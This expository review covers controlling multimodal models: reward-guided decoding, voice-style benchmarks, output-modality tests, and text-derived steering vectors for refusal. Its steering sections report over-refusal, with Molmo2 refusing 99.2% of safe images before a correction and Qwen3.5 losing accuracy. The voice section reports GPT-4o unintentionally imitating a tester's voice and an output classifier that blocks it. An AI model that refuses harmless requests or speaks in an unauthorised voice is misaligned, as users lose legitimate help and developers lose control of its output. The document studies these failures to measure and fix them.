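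LLaVA-1.5 took 1.4 seconds to write a description with ordinary decoding, 6.8 with ten candidates and 14.8 with thirty, on the same graphics processor. The first ten candidates brought most of the benefit, cutting the share of invented objects on COCO from 15.1 to 5.8 per cent, while thirty cut it only to 4.5. Choosing sentence by sentence was also more efficient. Five candidates per sentence gave fewer invented objects than thirty complete descriptions, because the software can drop an invented object before the model writes more about it.

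### What the developer can count on

The methods need different access and cover different parts of the request.

| Method | Three points in valid JSON | Every vehicle, nothing invented | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | More likely | Depends on the training data | Weights or a training service |
| Constrained decoding | Guaranteed for rules the software supports, if the output finishes | No direct effect | Generation loop, or a provider that accepts schemas |
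| Reward-guided decoding | No direct effect | More likely | Sampling, continuing a partial answer, and reward models |

Reward-guided decoding doesn't require the weights or token probabilities of the model it controls, and Mañas and colleagues used the same reward models with three language models. If a provider doesn't let the developer continue a partial answer, she can request several complete descriptions and keep the best one, but this costs more for the same quality.

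When code can check an answer, the developer can also reject a bad one and ask again. If a model returned valid JSON nine times in ten and its failures were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. She can't do this for the vehicles, because she has no check that reliably detects a missing van.

The developer could combine the methods by letting the model propose each string under the schema and scoring the text inside the quotation marks. Mañas and colleagues tested only ordinary descriptions, so the candidates might be worse in JSON, where Wang and colleagues found a loss of content. She could avoid this loss by having the description written first and converted to JSON afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did for their training data. The conversion could still drop or alter a vehicle, but she could catch that by comparing the two texts.

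### When the judge or the reward model is wrong

Judge models made few errors on individual constraints. On MM-IFEval, the automatic checks agreed with people on 147 of 162 constraints (90.74 per cent). On OmniCap-IF, GPT-5-mini, the best of three judges, agreed with people 94.7 per cent of the time.

Such errors add up when an instruction counts as successful only if it passes every check. If each judgement on OmniCap-IF has an independent 5.3 per cent chance of being wrong, about 32 per cent of instructions with seven constraints will contain at least one wrong judgement, and perfect answers would score only about 68 per cent on whole instructions. This may partly explain why people score only 35.3 per cent. Small differences between models on the same measure mean little.

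Unlike a judge's mistake, which makes a score wrong, a reward model's mistake changes the description that the user receives. The search makes such mistakes matter more, because the highest-scoring of 30 candidates may be one that the reward model overrates. The precision reward chose the better description in 82 per cent of pairs similar to its training data, but in only 68 per cent of pairs from another dataset (guessing would give 50 per cent). It was still accurate enough to reduce invented details overall on the benchmarks.

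The recall reward relies on a detector that found only 56 per cent of the objects on COCO, and 63 per cent of its detections were correct. If the detector misses the van, a sentence earns nothing for mentioning it. If the detector mistakes a shed for a truck, a sentence can earn credit for a truck that isn't there. The formula also counts matching nouns rather than objects, so "a taxi, a cab and a car" could earn three matches for one taxi. This may help explain why recall on COCO rose by only 4 points at *w* = 0 while the share of invented objects rose by 9.

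When Mañas and colleagues added 83,000 preference pairs from another source to the precision reward's training data, the share of invented objects on COCO at *w* = 0.5 rose from 5.3 to 7.8 per cent. Replacing the detector raised recall on COCO from 78.6 to 82.0 per cent but lowered it on AMBER from 60.8 to 53.5. The developer needs a detector that is good at vehicles. The original one, OWLv2, can search for any object named in words, so she could restrict it to a list of vehicles and measure how often it misses a van in her own photographs before she chooses a weight.

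## Controlling spoken style and the form of the output

If the developer's app reads its description of the street aloud, she has to specify how it speaks as well as what it says. She may want a calm tone, a slow pace and the same voice every time, and the speech should match the text on the screen. A model may read an accurate description in an excited voice, or speak calmly but stop halfway through a description that appears in full on the screen, and checking the text alone would not reveal either fault.

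### Instructions about words and about voice

*VocalBench-zh* (2025), a benchmark of Mandarin conversation from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Ant Group, contains 1,000 spoken instructions: 300 on content, 200 on style, 200 on the voice, and 300 on the user's situation, the format, and matters specific to Mandarin such as idioms and dialects. The style instructions mostly concern wording, for example answering in the manner of the poet Li Bai.

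The voice instructions come in four sets of 50. In the first set, the model must repeat a sentence. In the other three, it must also use a stated emotion, a stated speed, or both, such as speaking angrily at half the user's speed. A language model judges the content. Software estimates the speed from the length of the recording, and a classifier called emotion2vec estimates the probability that the voice expresses the requested emotion. A reply fails if it breaks any part of the instruction.

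The developers tested 14 open models and a cascade of Whisper, the text model Qwen3-8B and the speech synthesiser CosyVoice2. The table shows how many instructions of each kind, out of 50, some of these systems followed.

| Instruction | Qwen3-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sentence | 47 | 41 | 37 | 22 | 38 |
| Repeat it with an emotion | 10 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
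| Repeat it at a set speed | 5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Repeat it with both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Give a set number of points | 40 | 43 | 24 | 28 | 29 |
| Use or avoid keywords | 28 | 21 | 11 | 18 | 27 |
| Follow a change of topic | 46 | 40 | 37 | 39 | 37 |
| Suit the wording to the listener | 50 | 47 | 41 | 44 | 49 |
| Imitate a way of speaking | 48 | 14 | 0 | 45 | 40 |

Qwen3-Omni followed 733 of the 1,000 instructions, more than any other model, but used the requested emotion in only 10 of 50 attempts and the requested speed in only 5 of 50. No model passed more than 12 of the 50 attempts for either emotion or speed. When the instruction specified both emotion and speed, the 14 models together passed 7 of 700 attempts.

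Qwen3-Omni repeated 47 of the 50 plain sentences, so difficulty with repetition cannot explain its failures. It could more plausibly explain those of MiMo-Audio, which repeated only 22. Some emotion items contain a question, and a model that answers the question instead of repeating it fails regardless of its tone.

Larger language models mainly improved the content of spoken responses. VocalNet2 followed 28.3 per cent of content instructions with 1.7 billion parameters and 52.7 per cent with 8 billion. Its passes rose only from 4 to 5 on emotion and from 3 to 6 on speed.

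Even the passes are weak evidence of control. In a plain cascade, the synthesiser receives only the text of the reply, not the user's request for surprise or a faster pace. If this cascade worked that way, its 12 passes on emotion came from luck, classifier errors, or sentences that sound emotional however a system reads them. None of the 14 models did better on emotion. The developers note that Qwen2.5-Omni, which also passed 12, sounded almost entirely neutral. Only Kimi-Audio beat the cascade on speed, by 4 in 50, which could easily be chance.

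These scores don't separate a missing control from a badly calibrated one. A model that speaks one and a half times as fast when the user asks for double speed may fail the test, just like a model that ignores the request. Measuring actual speed against a range of requested speeds, as *GenCtrl* does for formality, would distinguish the two. The tests also predate Qwen3.5-Omni and its advertised voice controls.

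### Suitable words in an unsuitable tone

In another part of *VocalBench-zh*, users speak in an angry, happy, sad, surprised or neutral voice without asking for any particular tone. The model has to find suitable words and a suitable tone by itself. The score for tone is

$$a=\sum_i p_i r_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability, according to emotion2vec, that the reply expresses emotion *i*, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is a rating of how well that emotion suits the user's message. Suppose someone shares sad news, and the ratings are 4 for a sad reply, 3 for a neutral one and 1 for a happy one. If the classifier gives 10, 60 and 30 per cent to these three, the score is 2.5. The reply fails, because it needs at least 3.

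Qwen3-Omni's words passed in 98.8 per cent of cases, but its tone passed in only 40.6 per cent. GLM-4-Voice had the highest pass rate for tone, at 59.6 per cent, and its words passed in 96.4 per cent of cases. However, it followed only 2 of the 50 explicit requests for an emotion. A model's default tone can therefore be fairly suitable even when users can hardly change it.

A slightly different pass mark could change the models' ranking on tone, because their average scores all lie very close to it, between 2.94 and 3.17. For example, it could put Kimi-Audio ahead of LLaMA-Omni2, which passed more often (53.4 against 42.4 per cent) but had a lower average score (2.98 against 3.17).

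### When the speech and the text disagree

To find out how well a model's written and spoken replies agree, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SOVA-Bench*, transcribed the speech and compared the transcript with the text. Their measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, missing and added words, and *N* is the number of words in the text. If the text of a reply has 40 words and the speech stops after 30, the rate is 25 per cent.

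The next table also gives a language model's rating of the content and a rating of the sound from UTMOSv2, a program that predicts how people would score a recording. Higher ratings and lower word error rates are better.

| Model | Word error rate (%) | Content | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 4.71 | 3.28 | 3.61 |
| Moshi | 5.94 | 1.57 | 2.43 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 10.02 | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Mini-Omni | 10.04 | 1.44 | 3.62 |
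| Freeze-Omni | 10.96 | 3.20 | 3.46 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 25.92 | 1.68 | 3.66 |

Mini-Omni2 had the best sound quality but the worst agreement between its speech and its text, mainly because the speech often stopped too early. Moshi spoke its text accurately, but much of that text was irrelevant to the request.

The word error rate also includes the transcriber's mistakes. In the same study, Whisper got 1.8 to 3.6 per cent of words wrong on test recordings of people reading aloud. If the transcriber of the replies was about as accurate, much of LLaMA-Omni's 4.71 per cent may come from transcription mistakes.

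A correct written answer can become useless if the speech doesn't match it. *VocalBench-zh* counts a spoken answer as correct only if fewer than 5 per cent of its phonemes differ from the written answer. By this standard, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on questions about foreign countries fell from 91.1 per cent in text to 65.9 in speech. GLM-4-Voice was much less accurate in text, but its accuracy fell only slightly, from 47.8 per cent to 45.3 in speech. Whisper again transcribed the replies, so some of Qwen3-Omni's loss may come from foreign names that it pronounced correctly but Whisper transcribed wrongly.

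Longer replies contained more errors. Step-Audio-2-Mini had the lowest phoneme error rate on short factual answers, at 1.5 per cent, but 33.9 per cent on the benchmark's main measure of clarity. The developers found repeated, missing and unrelated passages in its long spoken replies.

### Separating the words from the manner of speaking

One way to control tone without changing the words is to represent the two separately. *EMOVA* (Chen, Gou and colleagues, 2024), an early omni-modal model, takes this approach. Its speech encoder splits a recording into content and style, then turns the content into 25 units a second, each drawn from a codebook of 4,096 entries. The language model works only with these units.

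EMOVA replies by writing the text, picking a style label and generating content units for the speech. A decoder combines the units with a vector that represents the label. Changing the label but keeping the units should therefore change the tone without changing the words. There are 24 labels, one for each combination of two genders, three pitches and four emotions (happy, sad, angry and neutral), but none of them sets the speed.

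On four test sets, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the correct emotion 77.6 to 82.5 per cent of the time and the correct pitch 84.7 to 97.7 per cent of the time. In a separate test of the decoder, a classifier recognised three of the four emotions more than 80 per cent of the time. If choosing the emotion and expressing it each succeed about 80 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, the voice will express the right emotion in about 64 per cent of replies.

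These figures probably overstate the system's performance. Chen and colleagues took the test dialogues from the same synthetic data as the training set, and GPT-4o inferred the reference labels from the conversation. The first result therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than response to a user's request. The style vectors come from the recordings that Emotion2Vec labelled with the highest confidence, which should make the resulting emotions easy for a classifier to recognise.

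The label is a separate field in the model's output, so a developer could still overwrite "happy" with "neutral" before the decoder runs, which most speech models don't allow. But she could not ask for a slightly warmer voice, because no label corresponds to it.

Later systems mostly drop the fixed labels. Some, such as GLM-4-Voice, generate text and speech tokens together in one network. Others, including the Qwen-Omni models and MiMo-Audio, use a separate component to produce the speech. Neither design gave reliable control of emotion on *VocalBench-zh*. Qwen3.5-Omni accepts voice descriptions and samples, which allow many more styles than 24 labels.

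The benchmark paper suggests that a stronger language model will not be enough, and that speech generation may need to depend explicitly on acoustic features. EMOVA does a simple version of this, but the benchmark's tests did not include it.

### Keeping to an authorised voice

A model can also produce a voice that nobody requested. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports rare cases during testing in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one case, according to The Decoder, GPT-4o shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

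OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices it had created with voice actors. It also added a classifier that checks the audio while the model is speaking and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the chosen voice. The model can still imitate someone, but the classifier stops the user from hearing the result, much as a developer can reject invalid JSON after the model has written it.

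The company reports that the system caught 100 per cent of meaningful deviations in internal tests. The tests included other preset voices, voices the model had copied from the prompt, and recordings of people. *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a Chinese summary of the document, gives the classifier's recall as 1.0 and its precision as 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. A precision of 0.96 means that 4 in every 100 blocked samples were in the permitted voice. False alarms would make up a larger share of the blocks in ordinary use, where deviations are rare.

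OpenAI still limits GPT-Live in ChatGPT to preset voices, whereas Qwen3.5-Omni and the Gemini Live API offer voice copying. Whether imitating a voice counts as a failure therefore depends on what the developer and the user have authorised.

### Whether the requested kind of output appears at all

A user who wants a model to talk her through an omelette recipe while she cooks needs audio, and even well-written text won't help much. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) tests whether models return the kinds of output a request calls for. Its 893 English prompts cover text, images, audio, video and documents. Of these, 342 combine two or three kinds of input and 154 need two or three kinds of output. Some prompts specify the form of the output, such as a CSV file, while others leave the model to infer it.

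The benchmark's main score grades the content of each output. But the models returned too few outputs to grade, so Patel and colleagues mainly report a supplementary score, which measures only whether the right kinds of output are present. For each prompt, precision *P* is the share of returned kinds that the request needed, and recall *R* is the share of needed kinds that the model returned. The presence score combines them:

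$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If someone asks for a list of ingredients and a video, and the model returns only the list, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. Extra text carries no penalty. The table gives the averages in per cent. An input failure is a failed request, usually because the model does not accept one of the inputs.

| Model | Presence score | Recall | Every needed kind returned | Input failures |
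|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 33.8 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27.2 | 25.4 | 20.3 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4 | 23.6 | 18.6 | 8.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.3 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 37.0 |

Text alone is enough for 137 of the prompts, so a model that accepted every input but replied only in text would return everything needed 15.3 per cent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below that because they could not process more than a third of the prompts. The Gemini models scored a little above it, partly because Patel and colleagues also counted links to existing images and videos. No model returned any audio, even as a link.

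These results mostly reflect what the companies connect to each model. The researchers used the models' APIs without tools, and only GPT-5.4 could generate images as well as text. The others could generate only text. The researchers did not test voice models that produce speech, such as gpt-realtime-2 and gemini-3.8-live, or finished products that add an image generator to a text model.

Patel and colleagues do not report scores by the number of inputs or outputs, but the averages partly show the effect of needing several outputs. Recall can differ from the share of prompts where the model returned every needed kind of output only on the 154 prompts that need several kinds. The gap between the two measures is 2.8 to 5.1 points across all prompts, which is equivalent to 16 to 30 points on those 154. Models therefore often returned only part of what the user needed, such as the ingredients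 without the video. Each added kind of input gives the model another chance to fail before it starts, since one unsupported file is enough to stop it.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 tools for generating images, audio and video. They report that these models produced 71 per cent of the needed outputs, compared with about a quarter in the main test, so much of the original failure was due to a missing capability. But each model called a tool on only 189 to 502 prompts, although about 600 needed an image, audio or video. At least one model often left a suitable tool unused, which is closer to a failure of control. Image generators also make counting errors, so an image may be wrong even when a model does produce one.

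### How far automatic judges agree with people

Patel and colleagues also used the tools' outputs to compare an automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with people. The judge checked each output against written criteria, such as whether "crochet" is pronounced correctly in a recording. People marked the same outputs as correct or incorrect without seeing the criteria. The judge and the people agreed on 70.8 per cent of 1,499 outputs.

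Two graders who each pass about half the outputs at random will also agree about half the time. Scott's *π* corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *A<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance,

$$\pi=\frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The overall value was 0.41. Audio did best, with 73.6 per cent agreement and a *π* of 0.45, and images did worst, with 66.5 per cent and 0.28.

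Some disagreements were mistakes by the judge, which in one case gave the length of a 30-second recording as 20 seconds. Others arose because the criteria did not allow for every good answer, so 70.8 per cent may understate how well the judge applies the criteria. The judge may also have been biased towards its own family of models, since Google's models generated the images, audio and video.

These figures measure whether a recording contains the right thing, not whether a program can recognise anger or natural speech. *VocalBench-zh* does not yet include a comparison with human listeners, though its developers plan to add one. It uses emotion2vec both to select the emotional recordings of users and to grade the replies.

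Its measure of sound quality, an earlier version of UTMOSv2, depends partly on the content of the reply. LLaMA-Omni2 scored highest (3.66) and MiMo-Audio lowest (2.15), although MiMo-Audio was much better at answering questions. The developers found that short replies tend to score well, while lists and mathematical expressions lower the score. Having every model read the same sentences would give a fairer comparison of their voices.

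Moderate classifier error could not explain the poor results on emotion. If emotion2vec missed 30 per cent of correctly expressed emotions, a model with perfect control would still pass about 35 of the 50 items, but the best system passed only 12. However, errors at that rate could easily change the order of the systems that passed between 1 and 12 items, and only human listeners could determine which of them respond to the request at all.

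## Applying steering vectors learned from text to images and audio

Developers have far more text than images or recordings for teaching a model behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. A steering vector learned from text could make up for some of this shortage if it also controls the behaviour when the input is an image or a sound. The vectors that changed whether a model relied on an image, its prior knowledge or a caption don't show whether this works, because researchers computed them from inputs that included images.

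Researchers can compute a steering vector from text prompts in the multimodal model itself or in the text-only model it was built from. Adding the vector to the multimodal model while it processes images or audio tests whether the direction works for other kinds of input. If the vector came from the text-only model, the experiment also tests whether the direction still works after multimodal training.

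### Computing a vector from two sets of prompts

Suppose each activation at some layer has only two numbers. For two requests that the model refuses, the activations at the last token are (5, 1) and (7, 3), with an average of (6, 2). For two ordinary requests they are (1, −2) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, −1). The mean-difference vector is

$$v=(6,2)-(2,-1)=(4,3)$$

A new request produces the activation *h* = (3, 0). With a strength of *α* = 0.5, the edit changes it to *h* + *αv* = (5, 1.5), and the later layers use the new value.

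A simple score shows how far this moves the activation towards refusal. If *μ* is the average for ordinary requests, the score is

$$r(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 for the average ordinary request and 1 for the average refused one. The edit raises the score from 0.28 to 0.78. Adding *αv* always raises it by exactly *α*, whatever the request, so a vector strong enough to make the model refuse every harmful request may make it refuse harmless ones too.

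### Spatial relations and counting

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors in text-only models and added them to multimodal versions of the same models. They steered PaliGemma2-3B and PaliGemma2-10B with vectors from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and Idefics3-8B with vectors from Llama 3.1 8B.

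In a first experiment, PaliGemma2-10B was shown a yellow-orange image while a text vector for "red" was added at the image positions in layer 20. As the vector's strength increased, the model's most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. A vector learned from text can therefore change what the model reports about an image.

The main experiments aimed to improve accuracy. The researchers computed a mean-difference vector for counting by averaging the activations of counting words in a small set of sentences and subtracting the average for the other words. They also tried using the weights of a linear probe that separates the two groups of words. For a third vector, they averaged the directions of counting-related features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

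The researchers chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 questions with images from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions, so these settings, unlike the vectors, did not come from text. They tested each method on 150 other questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent when they added the vectors at the positions of the question's words. "Prompt" is the best of 30 written instructions.

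| Model and task | Unsteered | Prompt | Mean difference | Autoencoder | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, relations | 76.0 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, relations | 79.3 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, relations | 73.3 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
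| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 58.0 |

In Gan and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the largest gain on spatial relations was 7.3 percentage points, or 11 more correct answers out of 150. This is a relative gain of about 10 per cent for PaliGemma2-3B. When the researchers steered image and text positions together, the largest gain on counting was 3.3 percentage points, or five more correct answers. The researchers attribute the counting gain to the mean-difference vector in the abstract, but their full results show that it came from the autoencoder.

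Applying the mean-difference vector only at the image positions changed accuracy on spatial relations by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing how the model processed the question.

The researchers then kept the layers and strengths from CV-Bench and tested the models on five other datasets. The mean-difference vector raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, the autoencoder by 6.0, the probe by 3.9 and the prompt by 1.0. Idefics3-8B had an unusually large gain of 34.2 points on CLEVR, which asks about simple rendered shapes, with its counting accuracy rising from 59.8 to 94.0 per cent. Without steering, the model scored higher on a harder version of CLEVR (66.5 per cent), so its low starting score may reflect something other than poor counting, such as the form of its answers. Excluding this result reduces the mean-difference vector's average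 gain to 5.7 points.

Gan and colleagues also applied vectors for one concept to tasks about another. A vector for attributes, for example, improved answers about spatial relations, so the gains may not be specific to the concept. Because they chose a new layer and strength for each pairing of vector and task, these results don't show what happens to ordinary requests if a developer leaves one vector switched on.

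### The refusal signal in combined inputs

Refusal is a harder test, because a developer needs the model to refuse some requests and answer others. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented 520 harmful requests as text, images, audio or video, and in combinations of these. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90 per cent of them in any single format, but an average of 78.9 per cent when text came with one other format. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused only about half of the combined requests. The combined requests also take more reasoning to understand, so mixing formats may not explain the whole drop.

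The researchers computed a refusal vector from text at each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni and scored the other inputs on the 0-to-1 scale described above. Harmful requests in a single format stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Requests that combined formats reached about 0.95 at layer 12, then fell sharply and recovered only to about 0.7.

Wang and colleagues next computed a separate refusal vector for each format. A vector's length is the distance between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless inputs, so a shorter vector means the model separates the two less clearly. The image, audio and video vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 with the text vector and were 85 to 101 per cent as long. The vectors for combined formats had similarities of 0.73 to 0.86 and were 45 to 72 per cent as long. Wang and colleagues attribute 88.3 per cent of the variation in the signal to length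 and 9.8 per cent to direction, though this estimate comes from six vectors in one model.

If the signal weakens but keeps roughly the same direction, adding more of it should restore refusals. The researchers tested this by adding either the text vector or a shared vector at layers 15 to 17. The shared vector is the single direction that best fits the vectors for all the formats. The table gives average percentages for text combined with images, audio or video.

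| Vector and strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 95.2 |
| Text, 0.02 | 91.9 | 93.7 |
| Shared, 0.02 | 92.4 | 93.7 |
| Text, 0.05 | 94.5 | 80.0 |
| Shared, 0.05 | 94.5 | 82.2 |
| Text, 0.1 | 99.9 | 38.8 |
| Shared, 0.1 | 99.8 | 46.2 |

At the lowest strength, the text vector did almost as well as the shared one. For text with audio, the text vector raised refusals of harmful requests from 83.7 to 95.8 per cent and lowered acceptance of harmless ones only from 98.3 to 97.0. The shared vector's advantage, which Wang and colleagues argue is significant, appears mainly at a strength of 0.1, where the model refuses more than half of the harmless requests with either vector.

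The full method, OmniSteer, varies the steering strength by input. At each chosen layer, a small network takes the activation as input and sets how much of the shared vector to add. The network is trained to move activations for harmful requests above one threshold along the vector and keep those for harmless requests below another. The training examples include audio, images and video, so OmniSteer loses the advantage of needing only text.

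Across three models, OmniSteer raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 69.9 to 91.2 per cent. The next table shows averages of the published scores for each model before and after steering, in per cent. OmniBench tests general ability across several kinds of input.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests accepted | OmniBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4 / 97.0 | 90.1 / 83.9 | 40.4 / 42.5 |
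| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 80.3 / 94.3 | 83.0 / 81.8 | 31.2 / 29.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 61.1 / 82.1 | 84.7 / 83.9 | 39.1 / 37.9 |

Steering made some results worse, which the averages do not show. After steering, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 76.0 per cent of harmless spoken requests, down from 86.0 per cent. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused 54.9 per cent of harmful requests that combined text, video and audio, down from 58.4 per cent.

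Adding a safety reminder to the prompt raised the average refusal rate to 85.2 per cent without access to the models' activations. But it also lowered OmniBench accuracy by about 8 points on average, while OmniSteer lowered it by less than half a point.

### False refusals of harmless images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, derived the refusal direction from text alone and found why it can fail on images. In the models they examined, images tended to push activations towards refusal whether or not they showed anything unsafe. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, steering made the model refuse to describe 96.4 per cent of safe images.

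MARS corrects for this by showing the model plain images in random colours and subtracting the average activation they produce. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a harmless photograph gives (6, 0), an unsafe one (9, 2) and the coloured images an average of (7, 1). Scaled to length 1, *v* is (0.8, 0.6).

| Image | Component towards refusal | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless photograph | 4.8 | −1.4 |
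| Unsafe photograph | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Before the correction, both components are positive, so steering would push both photographs towards refusal. Afterwards, only the unsafe photograph has a positive component. MARS does not steer inputs with a negative component. It moves the others towards refusal by their distance from the nearer of two text averages, one for refused requests and one for accepted requests. It also uses text examples to choose the layer.

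The researchers asked five models to describe safe and unsafe images, and separately tested them on MMMU, the original, easier version of MMMU-Pro. The table shows the results in per cent, before and after steering.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 43.3 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 39.8 / 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 / 68.1 | 0.1 / 7.3 | 50.1 / 50.1 |
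| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 / 70.4 | 0.5 / 10.3 | 51.3 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 / 78.5 | 0.1 / 2.2 | 50.8 / 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 / 51.1 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 50.8 / 38.2 |

The correction reduced the share of safe images that Molmo2 refused from 99.2 per cent to 7.3 per cent. Refusing that many would still be a serious fault in an app that describes photographs.

Qwen3.5 had the fewest false refusals on safe images, but its MMMU score fell by 12.6 points, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. D'Incà and colleagues describe this drop as modest over-refusal. A developer who checked only whether the model still described harmless photographs would have missed the drop.

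The same text directions also worked on video, though unevenly. The refusal rate for harmful video requests rose from 28.8 to 88.2 per cent in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7 to 11.9 per cent in InternVL3.5. InternVL3.5 still failed to refuse 88 per cent of the requests, although the researchers call its result consistent with the others because the refusal rate rose 2.5-fold. They report no results for ordinary video tasks, so it is unknown whether steering made the models worse at them.

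### Steering only when the input calls for it

Another way to limit false refusals is to steer only on risky inputs. *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes AutoSteer, which uses a small classifier to estimate from one layer's activations whether a request is harmful. If the estimate reaches 0.5, AutoSteer makes a refusal more likely by changing the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. AutoSteer does not test transfer from text, because it does not add a mean-difference vector and its training data include images.

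On one benchmark, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave harmful replies to 60.0 per cent of harmful requests without steering, 4.2 per cent with AutoSteer and 2.0 per cent with steering on every input. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs was 61.8 per cent both without steering and with AutoSteer, and 60.8 per cent with steering on every input. On MMMU, accuracy was 48.4 per cent both without steering and with AutoSteer, and 47.8 per cent with steering on every input. Using the classifier instead of steering every input therefore prevented an accuracy loss of at most one percentage point.

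AutoSteer works only as well as its classifier. For Chameleon-7B, no layer gave a reliable signal when the harmful content was only in the image. AutoSteer reduced harmful replies to these inputs from 52.0 to 43.7 per cent, while constant steering reduced them to 29.3 per cent.

Refusal is also the wrong response to some sensitive requests. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Steer* that a model should decline to help with a crime but can answer a question about saving tax by suggesting a financial adviser. A single refusal vector pushes both answers toward refusal.

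Their method, L2S, avoids this by predicting a vector for each input. For every training example, the researchers add a desired and an undesired ending to the prompt and take the difference between the resulting activations. A small network then learns to predict this difference from the original prompt. L2S is the learn-to-steer method that Huang and colleagues later compared with AMPS. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on requests with images. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and another model rated quality from 0 to 9.

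| Steering | Replies rated unsafe | Sensitive questions referred to an expert | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 25.0 | 6.92 |
| Random vector | 18.3 | 22.4 | 6.36 |
| Average vector, all examples | 16.1 | 32.9 | 6.61 |
| Average vector, refusal only | 8.9 | 27.6 | 6.42 |
| L2S | 8.2 | 39.5 | 6.56 |

L2S reduced unsafe replies about as much as the refusal vector did and referred more users to experts. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 76 sensitive questions, so L2S's lead over the vector averaged across all examples is about five questions. Every kind of steering lowered quality.

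Parekh and colleagues also tested whether L2S could stop the model from claiming that absent objects were in a photograph. L2S raised accuracy on three sets of yes-or-no questions by 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points. A single average vector lowered accuracy on all three, presumably because the mistaken object differs from image to image.

### How far the shared direction can be relied on

The random vector in the L2S experiment reduced unsafe replies almost half as much as the method did. Some of the method's reduction may come from disrupting the model, because a confused reply contains less usable harmful advice. The main comparisons by Gan, Wang, D'Incà and their respective colleagues include no random vector. That omission matters less for the refusal studies, since disruption alone is unlikely to produce an explicit refusal.

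The evidence for a shared refusal direction is fairly strong, because vectors from different formats point in similar directions and a text vector restores refusals for combined inputs at a strength that barely affects harmless ones. The evidence for shared directions for spatial relations and counting is weaker, because the gains are mostly small and vectors for other concepts can produce them too.

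A steering vector that works across formats must still be applied at the right layer and strength. When D'Incà and colleagues steered every layer instead of the chosen one, InternVL3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 36.5 to 18.0 per cent, and Gemma 3 refused only 0.8 per cent of unsafe images, fewer than without steering. Stronger steering doesn't always make a model safer. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a strength of 0.03 made the model's reply more harmful than no steering, 0.07 still produced an unsafe reply, and 0.08 produced a refusal.

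A developer therefore has to test the settings on each new model, using harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary tasks. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so these experiments used only open models, with no more than about 13 billion parameters. Gan and colleagues' method also requires a text-only version of the model, so it cannot steer models trained on several formats from the start.
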